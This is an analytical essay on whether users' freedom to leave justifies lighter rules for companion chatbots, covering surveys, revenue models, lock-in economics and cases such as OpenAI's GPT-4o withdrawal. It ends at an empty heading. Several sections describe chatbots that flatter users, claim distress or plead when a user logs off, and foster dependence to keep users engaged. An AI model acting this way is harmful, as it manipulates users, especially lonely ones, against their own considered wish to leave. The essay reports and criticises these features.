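# Does the option to exit justify lighter rules for emotionally engaging chatbots?

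## Emotionally engaging chatbots and how they are regulated

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that sustains a human-like emotional relationship with a user over many sessions. Some companies build and market chatbots for this purpose. Other chatbots become companions through use. A person who opens ChatGPT for help with a cover letter may be telling it about a divorce a few months later. Lawmakers are now deciding how much to require of the companies that make these chatbots, and one recurring argument for requiring little is that users are free to stop using them.

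### Dedicated apps and general assistants

The best-known dedicated apps are Replika, Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. Replika gives each user one companion to name, dress and talk to, as a friend or partner. On the other four, users write and publish characters, such as a film villain, a strict tutor or an attentive boyfriend, for other users to choose from and talk to.

General assistants now have many of the same features. Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, names ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI as examples. Most use of AI for companionship also seems to involve general assistants. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that general assistants were much more common than purpose-built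 companions for this kind of use, 68% against 5%. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), an American survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 83% of the people who used AI for social or emotional purposes had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. This evidence is a little less direct, since some of that ChatGPT use was surely for work. Some of these people had customized a chatbot to be their companion, with 19% giving it a name and 28% instructing it how to treat them.

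This makes the category awkward to regulate. A rule for apps marketed as companions would miss most emotionally engaging chatbot use, while a rule for every chatbot would also cover homework helpers.

### How many people use them

Recent estimates of emotional use of chatbots among American adults range from 4% to 27%, mostly because surveys ask different questions. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), asked chatbot users whether they ever use one "for companionship". It found that 4% of all adults, or roughly ten million people, do so, and that 10% use one for emotional support or advice.

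The 27% comes from the Elon survey, three months later. Internet-using adults counted as "AI companion users" if they had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. These included romantic chat, company when lonely, role-play, talking over feelings, personal advice and amusement, which was by far the most common (66% of the group). Only 20% of the group had turned to a chatbot when lonely, which is about 5% of internet-using adults and close to Pew's 4%. In the same group, 32% had discussed their feelings, or about 9% of internet-using adults, compared with Pew's 10% for emotional support. The two surveys therefore roughly agree on similar questions.

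Use falls steeply with age. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) found that 20% of adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support, compared with 2% of those 65 and over. For companionship, the shares are 7% and 1%. In Britain, Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of adults had used AI in the past year for the broad category of "companionship, social interaction or emotional support", but only 4% did so daily.

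*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families on media. The survey described AI companions as digital friends or characters, and counted ChatGPT or Claude if the respondent used it as a companion. It found that 72% had tried a companion, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily. But when asked what the companions were for, 46% chose "a tool or program". A third reported some social or relationship use, including 12% for emotional or mental health support, 9% who treated the companion as a friend and 8% for romance or flirting.

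*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) also found that 12% of teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice, but its survey of 1,458 teenagers covered chatbots in general and didn't use the word "companion" to define the product. It found that 16% used them for casual conversation.

The more recent *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) reports a much higher figure. In it, 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17, or about a third of all children that age, had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI. But the wording is looser, so a single complaint about a teacher would count. About 13% of the AI users had such discussions at least weekly, and only 5% of all the children would take such a problem to a chatbot before a person.

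### How the products earn money

Many of these apps let people start chatting for free and charge later. Character.AI sells a $9.99 monthly subscription that offers faster replies, voice calls and priority at busy times. Sacra, in its analyst profile *Character.AI*, estimates the company's annualised revenue at $30 million in July 2025, mainly from that subscription. Replika relies more heavily on subscriptions. According to Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue*, Character.AI lets anyone join and then tries to turn its heaviest users into subscribers.

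A chatbot company's income from a subscriber depends on how long they stay. If a fraction *c* of subscribers cancels each month, the average subscriber makes 1/*c* payments. At $9.99 a month, the company collects about $100 per subscriber if *c* is 10%, and about $200 if *c* is 5%. A user who feels attached to a character has one more reason not to cancel.

Advertising rewards time spent more directly, since companies can show more adverts during a longer visit. Character.AI already sells adverts in its social feed. Bernstein argues that companion companies are increasingly turning to advertising, and that a firm that voluntarily makes its product less engaging will lose users to rivals.

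In-app purchases differ in that each further session is another chance to sell something. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind Talkie and its sister app Xingye, lists token-based purchases, subscriptions and online marketing as sources of income from its consumer apps. Across all of those apps, which include a video generator, about 1.8 million people paid in the first nine months of 2025, against an average of 27.6 million monthly users. Perhaps one user in sixteen, then, pays directly.

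A company may not want every user to chat for as long as possible, because it pays for the computing power behind each reply. According to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, the service handles over a billion queries a day, and $30 million spread over 20 million monthly users is $1.50 each per year. In the short run, a firm that relies on flat subscriptions profits most from customers who pay every month and rarely log in. Longer use helps such a firm mostly by reducing cancellations. A firm that relies on advertising or in-app purchases benefits from longer use itself, as long as an extra hour earns more than it costs.

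Nobody outside the companies knows reliably how long people spend with these chatbots. Character.AI's chief executive put the average at 80 minutes a day, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. *Character.AI Enters AI Microdrama Market*, by the app-market data vendor FoxData, gives a figure of 8 to 9 minutes for April 2026. The two figures may cover different groups of users or different ways of reaching the service, but they differ about tenfold, so neither supports a firm conclusion.

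### What builds attachment

Five features do most of the work of making a chatbot feel like someone:

- Memory: the system stores details from earlier conversations and brings them up later, so a user who mentioned a job interview on Monday gets a question about it on Wednesday.
- Persona: the character has a stable name, voice and temperament, and often an invented past.
- Simulated feeling: the chatbot produces statements that it missed the user, feels jealous or needs them, and on some apps these appear when the user tries to say goodbye.
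- Praise: the chatbot flatters and agrees, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy.
- Unprompted messages: the app writes first, with a phone notification in the character's voice.

In the Elon survey, 35% of companion users said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much, and 27% said it sometimes seems to want to keep them talking.

One explanation of why such features work is social penetration theory, which holds that people grow close by telling each other progressively more private things. A chatbot that is always available and never seems bored or shocked makes disclosure easy. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 companion users and found that human-likeness accounted for only part of the psychological impact they reported. That impact was most closely associated with how far users saw the chatbot as able to think and act, how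 strongly they felt a mutual awareness with it, and how engaged they were in the exchange. Hwang and colleagues then had 110 of these users talk once a week to a plain chatbot with no special design. From the third week, the users began to see it more as they saw their own companions. Repeated conversation may therefore have a considerable effect even without such features, at least on people already used to treating a chatbot as company.

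The experiment by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence of cause and effect. They adjusted one language model's internal activations to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Each of the 2,028 participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warm versions used humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and gradual self-disclosure, and they increased attachment on all four measures. The largest effect was on participants' feeling of being understood, which was about 10 percentage points higher than with the cold versions. The effect peaked at moderate warmth, and the most intense version put people off. Giving the model access to earlier chats made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it.

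Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour. The scores rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale, so ordinary assistants have been becoming more like the dedicated apps.

### The scale of possible rules

Governments can respond with anything from laws already on the books to outright bans. In ascending order of how far they reach into the product, the options are:

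1. General law against deception: a company may not advertise its chatbot as a licensed therapist.
2. Disclosure: the app must tell users that they are talking to a machine.
3. A duty to let users leave: cancelling must be as easy as signing up, and the delete button must work.
4. User tools: the app must offer a daily time limit that users can switch on.
5. Design limits: the chatbot may not claim to suffer when the user logs off, whatever the user has agreed to.
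6. Access limits: nobody under 18 may use the product, or nobody at all may until a regulator has approved it.

Here, "lighter rules" means rules that stop after the third step. They require the company to be honest and to let users leave, but they don't limit how it builds attachment. User tools go slightly further because the company has to build something it might not want to, although the user decides whether to switch it on. Design limits are the first rules that govern what the chatbot itself may do.

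There are serious proposals for each of the upper steps. Robb and Mann want usage limits and breaks, especially for heavy users in distress, and measures against "addictive engagement tactics". In *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), Common Sense Media backed legislation to ban companions for minors. Bernstein goes further and would treat companion chatbots somewhat like drugs or medical devices, with approval before launch and a power to recall products already on sale until their makers show they are safe. The first American state laws on companion chatbots combine several steps.

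Where a chatbot falls on the scale depends partly on how lawyers classify it. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* surveys competing approaches from recent legal scholarship. Carolyn Wheeler would have the US Food and Drug Administration regulate therapy chatbots as medical devices, which would move them towards the top of the scale. Clare Huntington of Columbia Law School starts from family law, which already intervenes in human relationships where one side has too much power over the other. Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero prefers product liability, under which injured users could sue over a defective design or a missing warning. Product liability does not fit neatly on any one step of the scale, because no regulator writes a design rule in advance, but a court that finds a design defective in effect sets one afterwards.

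An adult who uses a companion chatbot is free to stop, and may have chosen it because it is warm, attentive and always there. The question is whether that freedom to leave justifies stopping the law at the third step and requiring less of the companies that design these products, and if so, how much less and for which users.

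## The argument that users can always leave

The exit argument is the claim that because users can easily leave, the law should ask less of the designer. In conversation it is usually one sentence, something like "nobody forces anyone to talk to a chatbot". Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Adults may run their own lives, including in ways that other people think unwise.
2. A user who can leave at low cost and stays has chosen to stay.
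3. That choice is good evidence that the product serves the user.
4. When users leave bad providers, the lost custom pushes those providers to improve.
5. Responsibility for a chosen activity lies mainly with the person who chose it.

So, the argument concludes, the law should ask less of the designer.

A working delete button gives users formal exit, which means permission to leave and the technical means to do it. But Premise 2 requires effective exit, where leaving is easy enough that a person who has thought it over and wants to go usually does.

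The list also contains two arguments that can be made separately. Someone who thinks companion chatbots are bad for most of their users could still accept premises 1, 2 and 5 and oppose regulation on grounds of liberty. Someone who cares only about users' welfare could rely on premises 2, 3 and 4 instead.

### Where the premises come from

The classic source for premise 1 is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good is not a sufficient reason. He wrote that "over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." Mill applied this principle even to rules that bind only the seller, as rules for chatbot companies do. He objected to bans on selling poison because they restrict the buyer. Similarly, a rule that no chatbot may act jealous restricts an adult who wants a jealous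 companion.

Mill still accepted some rules. He would have let the state require a warning label on poison, because any buyer would want to know what was in the bottle. He denied that people may sell themselves into slavery, because the sale uses freedom to give it up for good, so his idea of liberty includes some power to leave. He was less sure about people who make a living from other people's vices, and he saw arguments on both sides of whether the law should let someone keep a gambling house. A company whose income rises with its users' attachment is in a somewhat similar position to the gambling-house keeper.

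Premises 2 and 3 draw on revealed preference, an idea that the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. Economists can't observe how much a person wants something, so they infer it from what the person chooses. If a shopper could afford either tea or coffee and buys tea, economists infer that the shopper likes tea at least as much as coffee.

With a chatbot, the options are to stay or to leave, and leaving has a price. Let *s* be what a user gains from another month with the chatbot, *a* what they would gain from the best alternative, and *k* the exit cost, meaning everything they lose or suffer by leaving. A well-informed user who acts on their own judgement stays whenever

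*s* ≥ *a* − *k*, which is the same as *a* − *s* ≤ *k*.

An observer who sees the user stay therefore learns only that the user's best alternative is not better than the chatbot by more than *k*, the loss from leaving. If *k* is close to zero, the chatbot must be about as good for the user as anything else they could do. If *k* is large, it could be much worse. Suppose a user would get 50 units of benefit from evenings with friends and 20 from the chatbot. The evenings are worth 30 units more, but the user will stay if the lost history and distress of leaving amount to 35. A company can also raise *k* without improving the product, and the increased retention will look like satisfaction.

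Present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to what happens now, can keep people using a product they plan to quit, even when leaving is free. Users who decide to stay are also choosing only between the chatbot and no chatbot. Their decision doesn't show whether they would prefer the same chatbot without, say, the guilt-laden goodbyes, which is the comparison that matters for most design limits.

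Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stated a version of premise 3 in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When Patel wondered how to keep people's relationships with AI healthy, Zuckerberg answered that "People use stuff that's valuable for them". In his experience, when a designer thinks a use is bad but the user finds it valuable, the user is mostly right. Patel broadly agreed, but doubted that TikTok users would say they were happy with how much time they spend there. His doubt seems fair, because Zuckerberg inferred value from use, and that inference holds only if leaving is easy and users act on their own judgement.

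*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard source for premise 4, but it is largely about the premise's limits. When a firm gets worse, its customers can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Exit works if the firm notices the lost revenue and has time to fix the problem. But easy exit can weaken complaint, because the customers who care most about quality are often the first to go. In Hirschman's example, the Nigerian railway's customers who would have complained most loudly switched to lorries, and the railway, which could count on public money, did not improve. He also pointed out that when all the competing firms share a fault, unhappy customers may just move from one to another.

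Both problems could easily arise with companion apps. Users who find a clingy character tiresome can cancel in the first week, which leaves the company with the users on whom clinginess works. The company also can't tell from its cancellation rate why people stay, because the rate falls when a change makes users happier and also when a change makes them feel guilty about leaving. A company can therefore keep its users even when it serves them badly.

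User complaints have changed a chatbot company's plans at least once. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many users found warm, with GPT-5. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that users protested that they had lost friends and romantic partners, and that nearly 6,000 people signed a petition. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to bring the old model back. This fits Hirschman's account of loyalty, in which attachment keeps customers around long enough to complain, and it is some evidence that users can discipline a chatbot company. But the users demanded the return of the model they were attached to, so the episode gave OpenAI no reason to make its chatbots less engaging.

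Premise 5 draws most on libertarian accounts of consent, such as Robert Nozick's in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick thought that the law should leave voluntary exchanges between adults alone, and that a choice can be voluntary even when the alternatives are poor, as long as nobody wrongfully made them poor. In his account, force and fraud invalidate consent. Lighter rules fit this view closely because laws on deception and disclosure address fraud, and a duty to let users leave addresses something like force. Manipulation is a harder case because it bypasses a person's judgement or exploits its weaknesses, which a company can do without lying or stopping users from leaving. Libertarians can stop at lighter rules unless they think manipulation invalidates consent, which would give them a reason to accept some design limits.

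### Who argues this way about chatbots

A free-speech group, a technology think tank and the head of OpenAI are prominent opponents of heavy regulation, but none of them argues against it on the grounds that users can easily leave.

*The case for treating adults as adults when it comes to AI*, by the free-speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), responds to lawsuits alleging that long conversations with ChatGPT caused delusions and emotional trauma in adults. FIRE regards a chatbot as an expressive tool because a person decides what to ask and which answers to keep. It points out that American courts have traditionally rejected claims against rappers or broadcasters over how a song or a violent news report affected someone who chose to listen or watch. FIRE argues that if the lawsuits succeed, companies will have to remove anything that might trigger their most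 vulnerable users, leaving every adult with a chatbot built for someone on suicide watch.

This argument combines premise 1, free speech, and a version of premise 5, but it does not depend on premise 3. FIRE says that adulthood includes "the freedom to err", and that freedom matters most when the choice is a mistake. It also grants that words can harm adults. So FIRE could accept proof that many users find it hard to leave and still reach the same conclusion. The speech argument bears most directly on what a chatbot may say. It is weaker against a rule about unprompted notifications at midnight, which is harder to describe as censorship of ideas.

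The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argues mainly from the benefits that users would lose. Its *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* opposes a Minnesota bill to ban recreational chatbots for minors. It also opposes a "duty of loyalty" in a North Carolina bill, arguing that companies unsure what the phrase means would make companions harder for everyone to use. But ITIF calls some other measures "much more reasonable": clear disclosure, a role for licensed professionals in mental health chatbots, and action against virtual rewards that encourage people to spend more time online. The last of these would limit design, so ITIF goes a little beyond lighter rules, though its concern there is mostly about children.

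*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a later ITIF report, advises lawmakers to leave time limits to parents and not to "scapegoat sycophancy" or spread the idea that chatbots are addictive. Its opening argument mentions adults mainly as people whom badly designed child-safety rules would inconvenience.

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI uses the phrase "Treat our adult users like adults" internally to mean extending freedom as far as it can without causing harm or limiting anyone else's freedom. This principle is close to Mill's. For example, Altman wrote that ChatGPT should not flirt much by default, but an adult who asks for flirtation should get it.

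Altman did discuss exit in a post the month before, during the GPT-4o protests. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduces a passage in which Altman called it bad if a user "wants to use ChatGPT less and feels like they cannot". He also called it bad if the chatbot nudges users away from their longer-term well-being without their knowing it. By that standard, users need effective exit, and a working delete button is not enough. Elsewhere in the post, which the AI Incident Database also quotes, Altman wrote that OpenAI values user freedom "but we also feel responsible" for how it introduces technology with new risks. He expected that treating adults like adults would sometimes mean "pushing back on users", according to Geekflare's *Sam Altman Talks About AI as ‘Life Coach’*. So Altman accepts premise 1 but doesn't conclude from it that users bear all the responsibility.

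### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI has had to apply the slogan to a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica for adults. Nolan reports that the company had already relaxed its written rules on sexual content in February 2025, in what it called a move away from "AI paternalism". Mind Matters' *Altman Says Adults Can Use ChatGPT to Create “Erotic” Content* (2025) reproduces Altman's 14 October announcement that ChatGPT would soon act like a friend for users who wanted that, and "not because we are usage-maxxing". Erotica for verified adults would follow in December. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reports that Altman justified the change by saying OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now relax its restrictions safely.

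Critics objected immediately, and Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age limits on R-rated films (Fortune, 2025). Futurism called this a "sweepingly libertarian vision", although Altman had made exceptions for harm to others and for users in a mental health crisis.

The launch then slipped into 2026. OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI, a group of eight experts, unanimously warned that AI erotica could lead to unhealthy emotional dependence, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The company's age-prediction system at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. In early March, OpenAI postponed the feature again. It told Axios that it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but had higher priorities, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays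 ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

Later that month it shelved the project indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, lists several reasons. Engineers struggled to train a model that would write explicit material without also producing illegal scenarios. Some employees doubted that the feature served OpenAI's mission, and some investors saw too little profit in it to justify the risk to the company's reputation. OpenAI said it would first study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and the existing restrictions remained in place, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

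OpenAI therefore withheld a product from willing adults, in part because it didn't know what attachment would do to them. The company acted on a doubt about premise 3 while still affirming premise 1. Departing customers could not have influenced the decision because nobody had used the feature yet, and exit can discipline a company only after the product is on sale.

In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that is not allowed to imply it has personal feelings for the user. This suggests that such a limit is feasible, so an argument for exempting adults from it has to rest on their being adults. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, goes too far in taking the launch as an admission that the company knowingly leaves harmful features in the adult version. OpenAI might reasonably think that simulated affection would mislead a 13-year-old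 but only entertain a 40-year-old.

### Whether a responsible user means a less responsible designer

The Next Web's *When the machine asks you to stay* (2026) objects that the slogan treats consent to use a tool as "the end of the ethical story". It notes that adults consent to drink alcohol, yet societies still have warnings and guidelines for drinkers. The objection applies to premise 5, which people often use to support two different conclusions: that the user bears some responsibility for what happens, and that the designer therefore bears less.

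Users are often partly responsible. Someone who talks to a chatbot until three in the morning has made a decision, perhaps a bad one. But the designer's responsibility doesn't shrink just because the user has some too. Suppose two drivers park in the same narrow lane and an ambulance can't get past. Either car alone would have blocked it, so the second driver's arrival doesn't make the first any less responsible.

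People may think otherwise partly because of how damages work. When a court awards $100,000, the parties have to split the cost, so a larger share for one means a smaller share for another. Rules that lawmakers set in advance don't require such a split. The law can require drivers to wear seat belts and also require carmakers to fit good brakes.

A better argument that a user's choice reduces the designer's responsibility would show that the designer contributed little to that choice. If a user spends weeks writing elaborate instructions to turn a recipe assistant into a girlfriend, the user has done most of the work. But if a company writes a plea for the chatbot to deliver whenever someone says goodbye, a user who decides to stay is making the decision the company designed the plea to produce.

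Four ordinary cases help to separate the two conclusions.

The exit argument is strongest in a case like a gripping novel. Suppose a reader stays up until dawn finishing a thriller and is useless at work. She could have closed the book at any time and been left with only a little suspense. She is responsible for her tiredness, and the novelist has done nothing wrong, even though he ended every chapter on a cliffhanger to keep her reading. He is blameless partly because she was free to stop, but also because he gave her the suspense she paid for, the book ends, and its text doesn't change when she tries to put it down. A companion chatbot has no built-in ending and can respond when a user tries to leave.

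Smokers are formally free to quit at any time, since no contract binds them to keep buying cigarettes. Many who resolve to quit fail anyway because of nicotine. It makes sense to hold the smoker somewhat responsible for continuing and the manufacturer heavily responsible for selling an addictive product. Besides requiring warnings, US law limits the product's design. It has banned fruit and sweet flavours in cigarettes since 2009, for adults as well as children. Determining whether chatbots are similarly hard to quit would require evidence about chatbots themselves.

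A man signs a one-year gym contract, stops going in February and discovers that he can cancel only by registered letter. He owes the fees he agreed to, but the gym is at fault for making it hard to cancel. Lighter rules are enough here because that difficulty is the only problem. Once the gym lets members cancel online, there is no need to regulate the service itself. The same remedy should work for a chatbot when the obstacle to leaving is of this kind, such as a hidden cancel button.

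Suppose you get up to leave and your friend says she can't bear to be alone tonight. You are free to go, and leaving would cause you only discomfort. If her distress is real, she has given you a reason to stay, and you are responsible for how you weigh it. If she is faking it because she gets paid for every hour you stay, she has manipulated you, and your freedom to leave doesn't excuse her. A chatbot that begs a user not to log off seems more like the friend who is faking, at least if nothing in the system feels distress. Knowing that it is a machine helps the user, but people can know that a plea is artificial and still feel its pull.

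In three of the four cases, the person who stays bears some responsibility and another party is also at fault. The remedies differ, however. A duty to let people leave would solve the problem with the gym but not the one with the friend, where the plea itself is wrong.

### Which premises evidence can settle

Premises 3 and 4 are empirical. Researchers could test premise 3 by paying some users to stop for a month and then comparing their well-being with that of people who carried on. For premise 4, they could check whether companies that add manipulative features lose customers, and whether those companies then remove the features. Premise 2 is partly empirical too, since researchers could measure how hard it is to leave, for instance by counting how many people who decide to quit have done so six months later. How easy leaving must be before staying counts as a free choice is a moral question.

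Premises 1 and 5 are moral claims, so no survey could disprove them. Evidence can still affect how far they apply. Adults' right to run their own lives gives less protection to a company that has interfered with their choices, and their share of responsibility for those choices depends partly on what the designer did. Moving from the premises to what the law should require also takes a moral judgement, which weighs the freedom of adults who are content with the product against harm to those who want to leave but don't.

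## What leaving costs a user

The exit argument's second premise applies only to users who can leave without much difficulty or loss. Formal exit is fairly easy to check, because anyone can open the app, find the delete button and see whether it works. A user has effective exit if a considered wish to leave usually results in leaving. This is harder to establish because it can differ between users of the same app. A man who downloaded Replika last week out of curiosity has effective exit. A woman who has talked to her Replika every night since her divorce may not, even though she has the same working delete button.

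The word "considered" excludes passing moods. Someone who decides to quit the app after a bad conversation and returns the next morning hasn't shown that leaving is hard. The definition says "usually" because a few people would struggle to leave anything.

### Four things a user might leave

"Leaving a chatbot" can mean at least four things:

- Ending a conversation: closing the app and going to bed.
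- Closing an account: cancelling the subscription and deleting the data.
- Giving up a persona: parting with one particular character and the past the user shares with it.
- Giving up chatbot companionship altogether: no longer turning to any chatbot for company.

Each of these can be easy while another is hard. A user may struggle to end a conversation, particularly if the chatbot resists the goodbye, yet cancel the subscription without regret. Another may delete his account in a minute but install a rival app within days. A third may lose interest in chatbots entirely but keep paying for a subscription she has forgotten. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users kept their accounts and old conversations but lost the persona they cared about.

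Quitting companion chatbots altogether is hard to study, partly because people who succeed tend to stop posting about it. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit groups about the harms of AI, one for people who feel addicted to chatbots. Relapse, recovery and support was the main theme of 153 posts, about 13% of those they sorted by theme. People join such a group because they are struggling, so the posts show that some users find quitting hard, but not how many.

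A legal duty to let users leave mostly covers closing the account, which is enough for someone who is tired of paying. But customers will be slow to switch to a rival if they can't take the persona with them. A user whose chatbot has replaced friends would lose companionship altogether by leaving.

### The parts of the exit cost

Money is often the smallest part of what a user loses by leaving. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) lists Replika's prices as $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. A monthly subscriber who leaves loses a few weeks of paid service at most. A lifetime subscriber who leaves after six months loses the remaining years of service and may have to pay again for a rival. The $299.99 itself shouldn't count as a cost of leaving, because she wouldn't recover it by staying.

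The effort of leaving includes finding the cancellation page and saving anything worth keeping. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, an export can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link for one requested in the settings expires after 24 hours. The user has to be signed in to the same account to download it. So a person who decides to quit but wants to save their conversations may have to keep the account open for another week, and could change their mind in that time.

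A user who leaves also loses their history with the chatbot. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* advertises stored details as a way to "spend less time repeating yourself", and a user who leaves has to provide those details again. The loss is greater on a companion app. DeleteMe, a company that helps people remove personal data from the internet, warns that deleting a Character.AI account permanently removes access to its chats and characters.

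Grief is distress at losing the companion itself, beyond missing what it did. It is the part of leaving least like cancelling a music subscription, and a better cancellation page doesn't reduce it.

Finally, the user may have nobody else to turn to. Many people are already lonely when they come to chatbots, and the company didn't cause that. But using a chatbot may also make turning to other people less appealing. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study run with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned to personal topics, the preference for taking personal issues to a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences barely changed among people assigned to non-personal topics. These are stated preferences, and someone can come to prefer the chatbot without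 losing any friends. But if people act on these preferences, their friendships will weaken from neglect, and they will have less to go back to with each month of use.

### How a private history locks a user in

Economists call the cost of moving from one seller to another a switching cost. The standard survey is *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007) by Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer. In their account, a customer who has put time or money into one seller's product, and would have to do so again with another, will accept a somewhat worse deal rather than move. Sellers know this, so they compete hard for new customers, often with free trials or low opening prices, and earn the money back once those customers are reluctant to leave.

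Someone who leaves a social network such as Facebook loses contact with friends who stay, and the only complete remedy is for everyone to move together. Users of a companion chatbot can move without consulting anyone, which ought to make leaving easier, but they leave behind a history of conversations that no rival has. The more they have used the chatbot, the more they lose by starting again.

This kind of lock-in should also be simpler to fix, at least in principle. If the obstacle is only the user's own history with the chatbot, letting them export that history as a file could remove it.

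### What an export can carry over

ChatGPT users can upload their exported conversations to a new chat in another personal ChatGPT account, where the model can consult the file. But OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* explains that this doesn't restore the old chats as separate conversations or move memories, custom instructions or settings. Anthropic doesn't let users import exported data into another personal Claude account.

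Companies are more helpful to users who are arriving than to those who are leaving. In March 2026 Google introduced tools for bringing a history from other chatbots into Gemini. Sanglaji (2026), in *Make the switch*, conceded that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes the procedure. The user pastes a prompt into the old chatbot, which writes a summary of what it knows about the user, and the user then pastes the summary into Gemini. Past chats are transferred separately as a ZIP file. Google doesn't offer the feature to under-18s, or to anyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Among companion services, JanitorAI's *Character.ai Exporter* is a browser extension that copies a user's characters out of Character.AI, a rival service. These tools are evidence for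 the exit argument, because here competition is making it easier to leave without any law requiring it.

Facts and character descriptions therefore transfer fairly well, but the model that turned them into a personality stays with the company. In *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, a theoretical paper mainly about robots, Ru (2026) proposes that people recognise a particular companion by its appearance and voice, its usual behaviour, and their shared history. An export preserves much of the history, some of the behaviour and perhaps none of the voice. Ru also cites a 2013 experiment in which moving an artificial agent's memory of earlier interactions into a new body was not enough by itself to make people feel strongly that it was the same agent.

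The GPT-4o episode is a harsher test of portability than any export, because users' history stayed in the same app. Even so, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". If an intact history couldn't preserve the persona for such a user, an exported ZIP file probably can't either.

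### A worked example of lock-in

Suppose a user pays 10 a month for a companion that is now worth 8 a month to her, and she expects to keep it for 24 more months. If she stays, she loses 2 a month, or 48 in total. If leaving would be as bad for her as a one-time loss of 60, counting everything from the paperwork to the grief, she does better by staying. This is true even if she isn't addicted, confused or weak-willed.

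In general, with a price *p*, a monthly value *v*, *T* months to go and an exit cost *k*, the user stays as long as

*T* × (*p* − *v*) ≤ *k*.

The lowest value that still keeps her is therefore *p* − *k*/*T* = 10 − 60/24 = 7.5. The provider can switch her to a cheaper model or add adverts until the product is worth only 7.5 to her, and she will gain nothing by leaving. Or it could leave the product unchanged and raise the price to 10.5. This calculation weighs every month equally. A user who cares less about later months would tolerate a lower value or a higher price.

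She wouldn't have signed up on these terms, since on the first day she had no history to lose. Either the product has got worse since then or she misjudged it. Farrell and Klemperer's account partly supports the exit argument. If buyers can see lock-in coming, companies have to compensate them with a good deal at the start, and a customer may lose nothing overall. But this requires her to foresee the 60. Shi and colleagues argue that people commonly start with ordinary tasks and drift into emotional support, and someone who doesn't expect to become attached can't bargain for a better deal at the start to make up for it.

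The example seriously weakens the third premise, because the company can infer from her renewal only that she is losing no more than 2.5 a month. A delighted user who values the companion at 15 also renews. The example also weakens the fourth premise, because she keeps paying as the value falls from 8 to 7.5, so the company has no reason to stop the decline.

High exit costs don't prove bad intent, however, because an honest improvement can also make leaving harder. Suppose the provider adds a better memory, which raises the monthly value from 8 to 9 and the exit cost from 60 to 90. The user is better off today, but the lowest monthly value that will keep her has dropped to 10 − 90/24 = 6.25, so the provider has more room to make the product worse later.

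The choice of rules depends partly on what makes up the 60. If 20 of it is effort and lost history, one-click cancellation and a complete export could bring it down to 40. That is less than the 48 she would lose by staying, so she leaves, and lighter rules are enough to solve her problem. If 55 of it is grief and loneliness, the same reforms could bring it down only to 55, so she stays.

### What happened when users lost a companion

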